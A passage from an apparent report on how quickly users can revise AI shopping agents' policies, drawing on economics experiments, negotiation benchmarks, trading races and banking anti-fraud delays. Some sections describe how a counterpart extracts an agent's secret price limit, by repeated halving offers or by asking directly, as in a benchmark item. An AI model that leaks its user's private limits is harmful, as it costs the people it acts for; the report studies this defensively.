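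A player who had written a complete plan before the game would never have needed to pay the fee, so the difference suggests that people learn to cooperate partly by trying things out during a game. Two players who are both defecting can start cooperating if one tries a friendlier rule and the other responds. Players earned 38 points a round when both cooperated and 25 when both defected, so a player who paid the fee would recover it after about 20 rounds if the opponent responded at once. A player who wasn't sure the opponent would do so had good reason not to try.

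Romero and Rosokha also simulated the process with strategies that mutate and compete. Cooperation fell at first in all the simulations. When switching strategy was free, cooperation later recovered as forgiving strategies spread. When switching cost 250 points, it recovered much later or not at all. But the simulations suggest that agents can experiment too much, because if they choose almost at random, nobody can learn what works.

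The experiment was small. Of the 138 students, the analysis includes only 74, all of whom answered every question correctly in a quiz about the software. They were spread over three sessions in each condition, and players in the same session influence one another, so there were fewer independent observations than students. However, an earlier version of the experiment that didn't select students by their quiz answers produced similar cooperation rates. The journal version, Romero and Rosokha's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2019), also reports that players learned to cooperate more when revision was free.

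The size of the fee matters more for agents. Relative to a week's shopping, a few extra taps in a settings menu are a much smaller burden on a household than the 250-point fee was on these players. The experiment is evidence against high revision fees and long lock-ins, but it is weak evidence on whether a warning screen or a fingerprint scan would do any harm.

### Fixed rules that nobody could see

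Schelling's buyer gained from a fixed limit only because the seller knew about it, so these results contradict Schelling less than they seem to. In Maastricht and at Purdue, players saw each other's moves but never each other's rules. A player who had written "cooperate as long as the opponent does" had no way to prove it. Opponents knew that the rule would be difficult or expensive to change, but this is not very reassuring without knowing what the rule is.

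The rules also did not commit players very firmly. A Maastricht student with a fixed rule could still override it for 3 points a round, and a Purdue student could pay to rewrite it. Limits on revision therefore took away much of players' ability to correct mistakes while adding very little to their credibility.

The same would be true of a household that locked its shopping policy for three months and told nobody.

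### Visible plans and last-second changes

In *Action Revision, Information and Collusion in an Experimental Duopoly Market*, Roy (2017) gave pairs of sellers two minutes to decide how much to produce and let some of them see each other's plans. Each seller met a new opponent in each of eleven rounds. Each earned 288 points if both produced 12 units, and 256 if both produced 16, the equilibrium. If one produced 18 while the other stayed at 12, the first earned 324 and the other 216.

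Each of the 96 participants played under one of three conditions. In the first, sellers could change their plans at any time but could not see their opponent's. In the second, they could see each other's plans, and whatever they had entered when the two minutes ran out became their output. In the third, they could also see each other's plans, but changes took effect only at random moments, which came every 25 seconds on average in half the sessions and every 50 seconds in the rest. The plans in place at the last of these moments became the sellers' output.

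The table shows the last five rounds, when sellers had some experience. The index is 0 when joint profits are at the equilibrium level and 1 under perfect collusion.

| | Average output per seller | Perfect collusion | Median collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden plans | 15.9 | 0 of 60 games | 0.00 |
| Visible plans, changeable to the end | 17.1 | 2 of 60 games | −0.49 |
| Visible plans, random updates | 14.8 | 37 of 120 games | 0.44 |

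When sellers could see each other's plans and change them until the end, they earned less than when the plans were hidden. In the last five rounds, 76 of 120 opening plans were close to 12 units, but only 14 final plans were. Sellers had opened near 12 to keep the other seller at 12, then jumped to about 18 in the last few seconds. When both did this, each earned 216, well below equilibrium earnings.

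Random updates made this trick unreliable. A change entered five seconds before the end had an 18% chance of taking effect in time when updates came every 25 seconds on average, and about a 10% chance when they came every 50. Switching earlier made the change more likely to take effect, but gave the opponent more time to see it and respond. The result broadly supports Kamada and Kandori's theory of revision games, in which players cooperate at first and gradually stop as the deadline approaches.

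In this report's terms, a random update is an activation delay of unknown length. The families' 24-hour notice works similarly. Roy did not test random updates with hidden plans, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on the plans being visible. The difference between the conditions also took several rounds to appear, which suggests that people have to learn how such a delay protects them. In this experiment, the delay protected collusion, which would have harmed the sellers' customers.

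Free revision supports much more cooperation when players' earnings build up continuously. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, a 2012 paper that Romero and Rosokha cite, Friedman and Oprea had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma of this kind for 60 seconds. When players could switch actions at any instant, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When they could switch only at the start of each of eight periods, they cooperated less than half as much, and when they chose only once, they hardly cooperated.

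With eight periods, a player who starts to cheat gains for at least 7.5 seconds before the opponent can respond. With continuous play, the gain lasts only as long as the opponent's reaction time. The same response lag limits cooperation between the household and the grocer. Roy's sellers could react just as quickly as players in continuous play, but only the final moment counted, and nobody could respond to a change made then.

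The weekly shop resembles Friedman and Oprea's game, because every order counts and the household can respond to bad conduct the following week. Letting both sides revise quickly should therefore help them cooperate. The single swap of baby clothes resembles Roy's game, so the families need their notice period.

### Delegates that nobody could correct midway

A few experiments come closer to the use of AI agents by having people act through artificial delegates. Several use the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must raise a set sum or risk losing everything. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six people started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every member gave 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left.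 If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

Eight of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves reached the target. When people chose one of five ready-made delegates to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when they set up a delegate themselves, 7 of 8 did. Nobody could change a delegate during the game. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegates work as commitment devices, because people cannot act on the temptation to hold back or on anger at someone who gives too little.

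The numbers are too small to establish that delegates helped groups succeed. With either kind of delegate, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 without delegates, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this unusual about one time in five. The comparison is also less reliable because the groups without delegates came from an earlier experiment. When three people played alongside three programmed agents, 11 of 16 groups reached the target, about the same rate as groups of people alone.

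Users may not want such delegates even if they work. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that most participants who had used a delegate would rather play for themselves next time. Those who had set up their own delegate were more willing to use one again than those who had picked one from a list.

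A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results. It put 460 people into groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of losing everything if it missed the target. Some people played for themselves, and the others programmed a delegate to play for them. They set what the delegate would give in the first round, how it would respond to the others' average contribution, and when it would switch to a second set of responses. Afterwards, the same groups played an unannounced second game, and people with delegates could reprogramme them first.

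In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with delegates reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 without. The gap came mainly from a version in which members could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round, where 91% of the groups without delegates succeeded, compared with about half of the groups with delegates. When members could give only 0, 2 or 4, groups with delegates gave more on average but did not succeed significantly more often.

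The delegates seem to have failed because they were imprecise. People playing for themselves could see in the eighth round that the account was 4 units short and make up the difference. The delegates carried on as programmed, and some groups overshot while others fell just short. If a group's total is as likely to land below the target as above it, the group will fail half the time, even if its average total equals the target.

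Reprogramming delegates between games only partly corrected the problem. When members could give only 0, 2 or 4, groups with delegates put an average of 91.8 units into the account in the first game, well above the 80 they needed. In the second game the average fell to 79.9, but some groups still gave more than 80 and others less.

A household that can revise its policies only once a month would be in a similar position. On the first of the month it can correct a cap that has been too high all along. But suppose it has joined three neighbours in a bulk order that ships only if they spend €80 between them, and this week their agents have stopped at €78. Next month's revision would come too late to save the order. Someone has to be able to add €2 today, and an override would be enough for that.

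Delegates seemed to help people recover from failure. Members of failed groups who had used delegates gave much more in the second game. Failed groups that had played for themselves, of which there were only seven, gave less than successful ones. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may see a delegate's low contribution as a mistake and a person's as a betrayal. Participants with delegates could also check whether it was a mistake, because they saw between the games how the others had programmed theirs.

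### Deciding early without being locked in

People who programme a delegate decide before they have seen what the others do, and they also give up the chance to change their minds. Most delegate experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

Some evidence suggests that deciding early is enough to make people more cooperative. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people programmed self-driving vehicles to be more cooperative than they were when they did the driving. They attribute this to selfish short-term rewards being less prominent in people's minds when programming than when driving. The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

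Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another study, led by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. They behaved just as fairly when no agent was mentioned and they only stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation. Planning ahead, rather than using an agent, seems to have made them fairer. But choices stated in advance usually bind the person who states them, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of being unable to revise.

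The Maastricht and Purdue experiments separate the effect of deciding early from the effect of being unable to revise, because all participants wrote rules in advance and only their freedom to revise them varied. Preventing revision did not increase cooperation in either experiment, and it often reduced it. Much of the benefit of delegation therefore seems likely to come from deciding early, and users could probably keep that benefit while remaining free to revise. This inference is tentative because the experiments used two-player games with no shared target.

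In these two experiments, people who could revise at any moment did not go back to reacting to every provocation, which would have lost them the benefit of having planned. Purdue players with free revision unlocked their rules about twice in a typical game, and Maastricht students changed theirs after 3% to 4% of rounds. An agent that asks for the user's approval before every response to a counterpart might well lead users back to reacting this way, because it would repeatedly remind them of the short-term reward.

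A designer could use this by asking users for their policies before a negotiation starts. The household would decide the most it would pay for the cargo bike before its agent contacted any sellers, and could still revise that limit if it later learned something new about the bike.

### When the agent is a language model

The delegates in these experiments followed short tables of instructions exactly. A language model can apply an instruction in different ways, and it may not adjust when circumstances change.

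In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the six-player collective-risk dilemma at risks from 0% to 100%. A player who cares only about average earnings should give nothing when the risk is below 50%. At a 10% risk, for example, keeping 40 units is worth 36 on average, while giving away 20 to be safe leaves only 20. Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk above zero, and four gave heavily even when there was no risk. Human groups do respond to the risk. In the original experiment with these rules, half of them reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

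Changing the instructions helped in some situations and not in others. When Huynh and colleagues added a sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3, but it still gave 19.8 at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from giving little at low risk (7.7 units) to giving its full share at high risk (20.1). A user who revised a policy this way and tested it in only one situation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent would behave sensibly in the others.

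Several models could identify which choice would pay more at a given risk but kept giving the same amount. These models often failed to respond to changes that mattered, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace revision with a conditional policy. Testing how an agent behaves is safer than asking it what it would do.

The models also had the delegates' problem of falling just short of the target. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues calculate that mixed groups containing Qwen3-235B would have reached the target in 92% of the games they failed if that model had given 2 units in the final round. A user who was watching and could override the agent for one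 round could have prevented many of these failures. The results come from one game and from the kind of models that companies might run in large numbers, so stronger models may do better.

People can also cooperate with a language model when neither side has made a commitment. In Anwar and Georgalos' *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, and could change their move in every round. Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough because the model was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so there was little to renegotiate.

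In their chats, people made threats as well as promises. They kept nearly all of their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. An agent with a conditional policy could carry out the threat every time, and a short activation delay would stop its user from canceling the punishment on impulse. Here, limiting revision could give a counterpart a reason to cooperate that most people cannot give on their own. But Terrucha and colleagues' delegates often fell short by accident, and an agent that punished every shortfall would punish those accidents too.

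## Who gains when a policy cannot be changed quickly?

An agent that reliably applies its user's policy also lets other people learn the policy. Suppose the household's agent reorders contact lenses and accepts any price below a secret limit of €68. The seller knows only that the limit is between €0 and €100. It can find the limit by repeatedly asking for the price in the middle of the range where the limit could still be.

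| Offer | Price | Agent's answer | The limit must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50.00 | Accepts | €50.00 and €100.00 |
| 2 | €75.00 | Refuses | €50.00 and €75.00 |
| 3 | €62.50 | Accepts | €62.50 and €75.00 |
| 4 | €68.75 | Refuses | €62.50 and €68.75 |
| 5 | €65.63 | Accepts | €65.63 and €68.75 |
| 6 | €67.19 | Accepts | €67.19 and €68.75 |
| 7 | €67.97 | Accepts | €67.97 and €68.75 |

After seven offers, the seller knows the limit to within €1 and can charge €67.97 from then on. If the seller would have accepted €50, the household overpays by almost €18 a box until the user changes the limit.

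The household is better protected when the seller can make fewer offers between revisions. If the agent orders one box a month and answers each offer by buying or not buying, the seller's search for the limit takes seven months, and a user who revises the limit every quarter will disrupt it. If the agent haggles by message, the seller can make seven offers in a few seconds, before any user could react. If the agent answered only one or two offers from each seller per order, the limit would be much harder to find, though the agent would miss some bargains.

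Small revisions don't help much. If the seller expects the new limit to be within €5 of the old one, it has only a €10 range to search, and four offers are enough.

### Agents that give their limits away

An agent that haggles reveals more than one that only answers yes or no. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four kinds of clue to an agent's private budget: how quickly it replies, how large its concessions are, how they change over the negotiation, and how many rounds it takes to settle. The paper proposes randomised policies to blur these clues, but only against someone who watches passively. It leaves to future work the case of a seller who chooses each offer to learn from the reply, as the lens seller does.

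A counterpart can also try to learn an agent's limit by asking for it. In one test item in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The owner tells the agent not to reveal the minimum, or even that there is one. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the agent would take. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instead tests a buying agent, which must infer the seller's hidden characteristics from prices and wording. Its rules forbid the buyer to lower an offer once made, so a seller who knew this could safely refuse each offer and wait for a better one.

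Language models may not yet be very good at exploiting what they learn. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites work by Miceli-Barone and colleagues in which models often failed to take advantage of the other side's limit even when they knew it. The benchmark therefore uses a harsher counterpart that follows a fixed formula. It is probably safer for a household to assume it faces a counterpart like this too, since a seller can halve a price range with a few lines of ordinary code.

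### Hidden and random limits

The user could hide the real limit from the agent as well as from the seller. If the user tells the agent that the limit is €55, the agent cannot reveal the real limit of €68. But it will also refuse lenses at €60, a price the user would gladly have paid.

The limit could also be random. Suppose the lenses cost the seller €40, and before each offer the agent draws a new limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between €48 and €68. The seller then has no single number to find, although it can learn from experience how often each price succeeds. At a price of *p* it earns *p* − 40 if the agent accepts, which happens with probability (68 − *p*)/20. Its best price is €54, which the agent accepts 70% of the time.

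The household now pays €14 less than before, but three times out of ten it has to look elsewhere. A fixed limit of €54 would have got the same price every time, because the seller would rather sell at €54 than not sell. The household saves money because its agent is willing to refuse prices the household could afford, and the randomness adds nothing to the saving.

But the household doesn't know the seller's costs, so it can't know that €54 is the right number. A conditional policy can avoid this problem by using other sellers' prices. If the agent pays at most 3% more than the cheapest of three other approved shops, a seller searching for its limit learns only what those shops charge, which the seller could have looked up. This works well if the shops compete with one another.

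### Out-of-date orders in share trading

Sometimes a counterpart profits without learning anything about the user, because conditions change before the user's policy can be updated. This happens constantly on stock exchanges, where traders leave limit orders, standing instructions to buy or sell at a stated price or better until filled or cancelled. Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share at £10.00 when news from another market makes it worth £10.02. The trader rushes to cancel while others rush to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even if everyone saw the news at the same moment.

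These races are hard to study because ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including those failed attempts. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

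Traders raced each other about once a minute in the average share among the largest 100. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, but the average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races, much of the time by trading against orders left by traders outside the six.

Traders who leave standing orders have to charge for this risk by setting a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that eliminating them would cut investors' cost of trading against standing orders by 17%. They put the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. They extrapolated that figure from nine weeks on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion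 depending on how close together messages have to be to count as a race.

Faster revision by individual traders would not solve the problem, because someone else can always be a few millionths of a second faster. Aquilina and colleagues favour changes to the exchange, such as frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at a single price. Traders who wanted an out-of-date order would then have to compete on price instead of speed. Exchanges have also proposed speed bumps, which deliberately delay orders by a fraction of a second. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade against a standing order but not cancellations, so the owner of an old order can withdraw it in time. Regulators have ruled on several such proposals but have not agreed on what, if anything, to require.

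A household could borrow the idea. Suppose its agent has instructions to buy a certain television from the first approved shop to offer it for €600. The manufacturer then announces a new model, and the old one drops to €450 elsewhere. An approved shop that acts quickly can still collect €600. If the agent's acceptances became binding only after an hour, the agent could check prices again and withdraw. The delay applies to the purchase, so the user can still tighten the policy at once. The drawback is that an honest shop has to wait an hour to know whether it has made a sale.

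Expiry also reduces this risk, because an order that lapses after a day leaves less time for news to make it outdated. But expiry doesn't help with the lens seller if the user renews the same €68 limit each time.

### Last-minute bids in online auctions

Online auctions show what happens when some people can respond in time and others cannot. On eBay, a bidder leaves a maximum with an automatic bidding agent, which bids only as much as it needs to stay ahead. Suppose a rival has left a maximum of €30 for a lamp but will raise it to as much as €80 if outbid. A household would pay up to €60. If it enters €60 days before the end, the rival has time to raise the maximum and wins. If it enters €60 ten seconds before the end, the rival has no time to respond, and the household gets the lamp for just over €30.

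Both the seller and the rival lose from this. But if the rival had set a maximum of €80 at the start, their bidding agent would have outbid the household immediately, at any hour. Slow revision hurts the rival only because the maximum in their policy was €50 below what they were willing to pay.

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared eBay with the auctions Amazon ran at the time. An eBay auction ended at a fixed moment. An Amazon auction continued past its scheduled end until ten minutes had passed without a bid, so an attentive bidder could always respond. They examined 240 auctions of computers and antiques on each site from 1999 and 2000. On eBay, the last bid came in the final five minutes in 40% of the computer auctions and 59% of the antiques auctions, compared with about 3% in each category on Amazon. Bidders placed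 bids in the final minute in 89 of the eBay auctions and one of the Amazon auctions.

Different people may have used the two sites, but that would not easily explain why more experienced bidders bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon. In a laboratory experiment reported in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) found that the difference in ending rules was enough by itself to produce the difference in late bidding.

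Late bidding can also hide what a bidder knows. If a well-known dealer bids early for an antique, others may conclude that it is valuable and raise their maximum bids. A dealer who bids in the last few seconds leaves them no time to respond. This may be why late bids on eBay were more common for antiques than for computers. Some experienced antiques bidders told Roth and Ockenfels that they bid late for this reason.

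Bidding late is risky. Of the late bidders who answered a survey, 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived after the auction closed, though this figure is rough because only a fifth of the people contacted replied. Lost bids tend to reduce the seller's revenue, but Roth and Ockenfels don't conclude that every seller should prefer an auction whose ending can be extended. This is because experts who can spot valuable items may prefer auctions in which they can hide what they know.

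### Shops that change their prices at different speeds

A shop may gain from changing its prices more slowly than its rivals. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers for about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sundays. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

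Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the faster shop can always undercut the slower one. The slower shop keeps its price high because it knows its rival will soon respond to a price cut, leaving it with few new customers. The faster shop then needs to charge only slightly less. The results below are for their example with two otherwise identical shops, with prices and profits shown as multiples of their ordinary competitive levels.

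| How fast the second shop is | First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As slow as the first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Can reprice once, halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Can reprice instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Both shops gain, though the faster one gains more. If both were fast, one of them would give up as much as 8% of its profit to be slow again. When Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers, differences in speed and technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' gains from buying by 4%. Some of the price gap between the actual retailers may have other causes, such as differences in their customers, although shipping and distribution costs explained little of it.

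A policy that compares prices across shops gives the household only limited protection against overpaying. If one approved shop's fast repricing leads all of them to charge more, a price 3% above the cheapest is still too high.

A shop whose software responds instantly to a rival's price can gain even more if it rarely changes its pricing rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives an example in which two shops would each charge 1 and earn 0.75 under ordinary competition, or charge 2 and earn 1 if they colluded. The fast shop's rule is to charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise to charge whatever price is most profitable given the rival's. The rival charges 2.15 because no other price would earn it more than the 0.76 it makes there. The fast shop earns 1.21, which is more than the 1 it would earn by colluding.

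This works only if the rule lasts. With the rival charging 2.15, the fast shop could earn about 1.44 for a while by cutting its own price to 1.38. If the fast shop were free to revise its rule, the rival would expect this cut and not charge 2.15. Without a lasting rule, the fast shop earns only 0.82. So it gains a great deal from being unable to revise the rule, while its customers can end up worse off than under collusion. The rival doesn't need to understand the rule. In simulations by Brown and MacKay, a rival whose software only learned from its results soon ended up in the same position.

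### How to mislead an agent that learns

An agent that learns from experience may revise its behaviour too slowly if it gives old experience as much weight as new. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how another party can exploit this slowness. A no-regret learner is a program that, in the long run, does about as well as if it had always taken the single best action. Many such programs favour the action with the highest total payoff so far.

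In the example, a trader repeatedly chooses Top or Bottom while the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell lists the trader's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose they play 100 rounds. The trader plays Top for the first 50, and the learner settles on Left. Then the trader switches to Bottom for the rest. Left's total soon turns negative, so the learner abandons it. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but it would have lost 50 in the first half, so its total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. The learner therefore picks Right, whose total is 0, and earns nothing, while the trader collects 2 a round and finishes with nearly 100. If the trader had announced a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom, it could have expected no more than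 0.

The learner's guarantee still holds, because no single action would have earned it noticeably more over all 100 rounds. But it missed nearly 50 points by choosing Right instead of Middle in the second half. The no-swap-regret algorithms mentioned earlier would have avoided this mistake by comparing Right with Middle over those rounds alone. Deng and colleagues prove that a trader facing a no-swap-regret learner can't earn more in the long run than it would by announcing its strategy in advance.

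*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) cites a 2018 result that in repeated auctions with one seller and one buyer, the seller can take the entire gain from trade if the buyer's software favours whatever has done best on average. A shopping agent that ranked shops by their average price over the past year would have a similar weakness, since a shop could charge low prices until the summer and still rank well after raising them. Ignoring prices more than a few weeks old would shorten the period in which the user overpays.

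Users can also gain by misleading their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study two firms whose software learns how much to produce. Each unit costs each firm 1/2, and if both report this cost to their software, each earns 1/36. If one firm reports 3/8 instead, its software produces more, the other firm's software learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive to misreport, and when both do, each reports 2/5 and earns only 1/50. Their customers benefit, because the price falls from 0.67 when both are truthful to 0.60.

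A false report works in this model because the user makes it once and leaves it in place while the other side's software adapts. The household's false limit of €55 could work the same way against a seller that learns, as long as the user didn't raise it to €68 whenever a purchase fell through.

### When tightening at once is not enough

If users can tighten a policy at any time, someone who notices that the price of the lenses has crept up to €67.97 can lower the limit to €55 that evening. The seller must then cut its price or lose the order. This helps only if the user notices, and the seller can keep the price increases small enough to escape attention. No user can tighten a policy in time to respond to traders who act within millionths of a second.

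In an auction, the slower bidder needs to loosen a policy by raising the maximum bid. Suppose the household's product lets users lower a limit immediately but makes them wait 24 hours to raise it. A user who enters €30 for the lamp, planning to go higher if necessary, can't raise the limit in time to answer a bid made on the last day. Amazon's ten-minute extension would be too short to help. The user can avoid the problem by entering €80 at the start, so a product with such a delay should explain it before the user chooses a limit.

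## Who gains when a policy can be changed in a moment?

Thieves who get into an account benefit when its policies can be loosened instantly. So do fraudsters who persuade the real user, counterparties who press for a concession, and companies whose products keep asking for wider permission. Making users wait before a looser policy takes effect is a strong defence against some of them but a weak one against others. A household that has to wait 24 hours to raise a spending limit may lose a lamp at auction, but the same wait can stop a stranger from spending its savings.

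### A thief in the account

Suppose a thief gets into the account and raises the household's weekly spending cap from €200 to €5,000. If the change takes effect at once, the thief can spend up to €5,000 within minutes. If it takes effect after 12 hours, the thief can spend only what is left of the €200 until then, and the user has that time to notice and cancel the change.

If the user is equally likely to notice in any hour, and takes *m* hours on average, the chance that a delay of *d* hours ends before they notice is e^(−*d*/*m*).

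| Average time to notice | Chance the thief succeeds with a 1-hour delay | With a 12-hour delay | With a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 hours | 85% | 14% | 2% |
| 24 hours | 96% | 61% | 37% |

A delay should therefore come with a prompt alert. For a user who takes a day to notice, doubling the delay from 12 to 24 hours cuts the thief's chance from 61% to 37%. Keeping the 12-hour delay but adding an alert that cuts the time to notice to 6 hours lowers the chance to 14%. The formula leaves out sleep, which is a reason to make the delay longer than a night.

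In January 2022, Singapore's banks and their regulator responded to a growing number of phishing scams, in which criminals trick people into giving away their login details. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *MAS and ABS Announce Measures to Bolster the Security of Digital Banking*, a new digital token, which lets a phone approve payments, would take at least 12 hours to start working. A thief may first try to redirect the customer's alerts. If anyone asked to change a customer's phone number or email address, the bank would notify the customer at the existing one.

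Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, requires a similar delay. When someone activates a token or logs in on a new device, the bank must block high-risk activities for at least 12 hours, according to MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* lists adding a payee and changing contact details as high-risk. A bank that neglects its duties under the framework can be made to pay for a phishing loss.

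Members of Singapore's state pension fund can cut their daily limit for online withdrawals to zero instantly, but an increase takes 12 hours, according to CPF Board's *What are the anti-scam security measures available to CPF members?*. The delay gives members time to stop unauthorised changes and matches industry practice, according to CPF Board's *Why is there a 12-hour cooling period?*. Twelve hours seems to be a convention, and a fund whose members check their messages once a week might need a longer delay.

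*About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes Apple's one-hour delay on changing the Apple Account password, the passcode and certain other security settings. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone trying to make such a change must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass the check again. Owners can choose to apply the delay everywhere. An hour would be short for a bank account, but people tend to notice quickly when their phone is stolen, and a thief who knows only the passcode can't pass the first check.

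Turning off the protection away from a familiar place also takes an hour, because otherwise a thief would turn it off first. A delay on changes to an agent's spending cap needs the same safeguard, since a thief could switch off an unprotected delay as quickly as the user could.

A delay on revisions, however long, does not stop a thief from using what the current policy already allows. A thief with the passcode can still make Apple Pay purchases on a protected iPhone, and the thief in the household example can still spend the €200.

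### A fraudster who persuades the user

Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Alerts and face scans do little against this kind of fraud, because the user already knows about the change and will pass an identity check. A delay helps only if the user has second thoughts or somebody else steps in.

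Singapore's major retail banks introduced a delay for such cases on 15 October 2025. It applies to accounts holding at least S$50,000 when an online transfer, together with withdrawals over the past 24 hours, would take out more than half of the balance. The bank then either rejects that transfer and later ones or holds them for 24 hours (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025). If a customer with S$60,000 sends S$20,000 in the morning and S$15,000 in the afternoon, the second transfer triggers the safeguard. Counting withdrawals together stops a fraudster from avoiding the rule by requesting several smaller sums on the same day. An agent's settings could likewise delay an increase to a cap based on the total of all increases over a week.

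In the United Kingdom, a bank must normally carry out a payment by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, it may take up to 72 hours longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). The bank must establish those grounds by the original deadline and can hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day at the latest. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police, and must pay as soon as it determines that it should.

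The British rule delays fewer honest payments than a fixed wait for everyone would, but it depends on the bank spotting the fraud. Firms that responded to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation pointed out that a payer who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank if the first refuses. The final guidance makes clear that a bank may use the wait to try to talk the payer out of the payment.

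A household's agent has the same weakness. Suppose a fraudster poses as the hardware shop and persuades the user to approve a new "warehouse" seller and raise the cap to €3,000 for a discounted kitchen. A day's wait gives the user's partner time to ring the real shop, but a convinced user in a hurry can pay with their own card instead. Singapore Law Watch's *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S'pore on the rise* reports a stronger remedy. Police in Singapore can restrict the banking of someone they suspect is being scammed, though few people would want the maker of a shopping agent to have that power over them.

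### Have these delays reduced losses?

The available figures do not isolate the effect of any of these delays. After the 2022 measures, phishing cases in Singapore still rose in the first half of 2023, but the average loss per case fell by 20%, according to a parliamentary reply reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government's Shared Responsibility Framework for equitable sharing of losses* (2023). The smaller average loss is consistent with delays giving victims time to limit the damage, but the banks had also removed links from their messages and started sending alerts for smaller transfers.

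The banks credit their security measures with averting S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025, but this covers all their measures and predates the 24-hour hold. In the first half of 2026, after the hold was introduced, total losses fell by 17.9% from a year earlier, to S$410.6 million, according to police figures. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all scam cases, which is consistent with a safeguard aimed at large balances. But the average loss per elderly victim rose by a fifth, to S$42,347, and the police credit the overall improvement to many things, including blocked phone lines and websites. Comparing similar customers with balances slightly above and slightly below S$50,000 would be a much better way to measure the effect of the hold itself.

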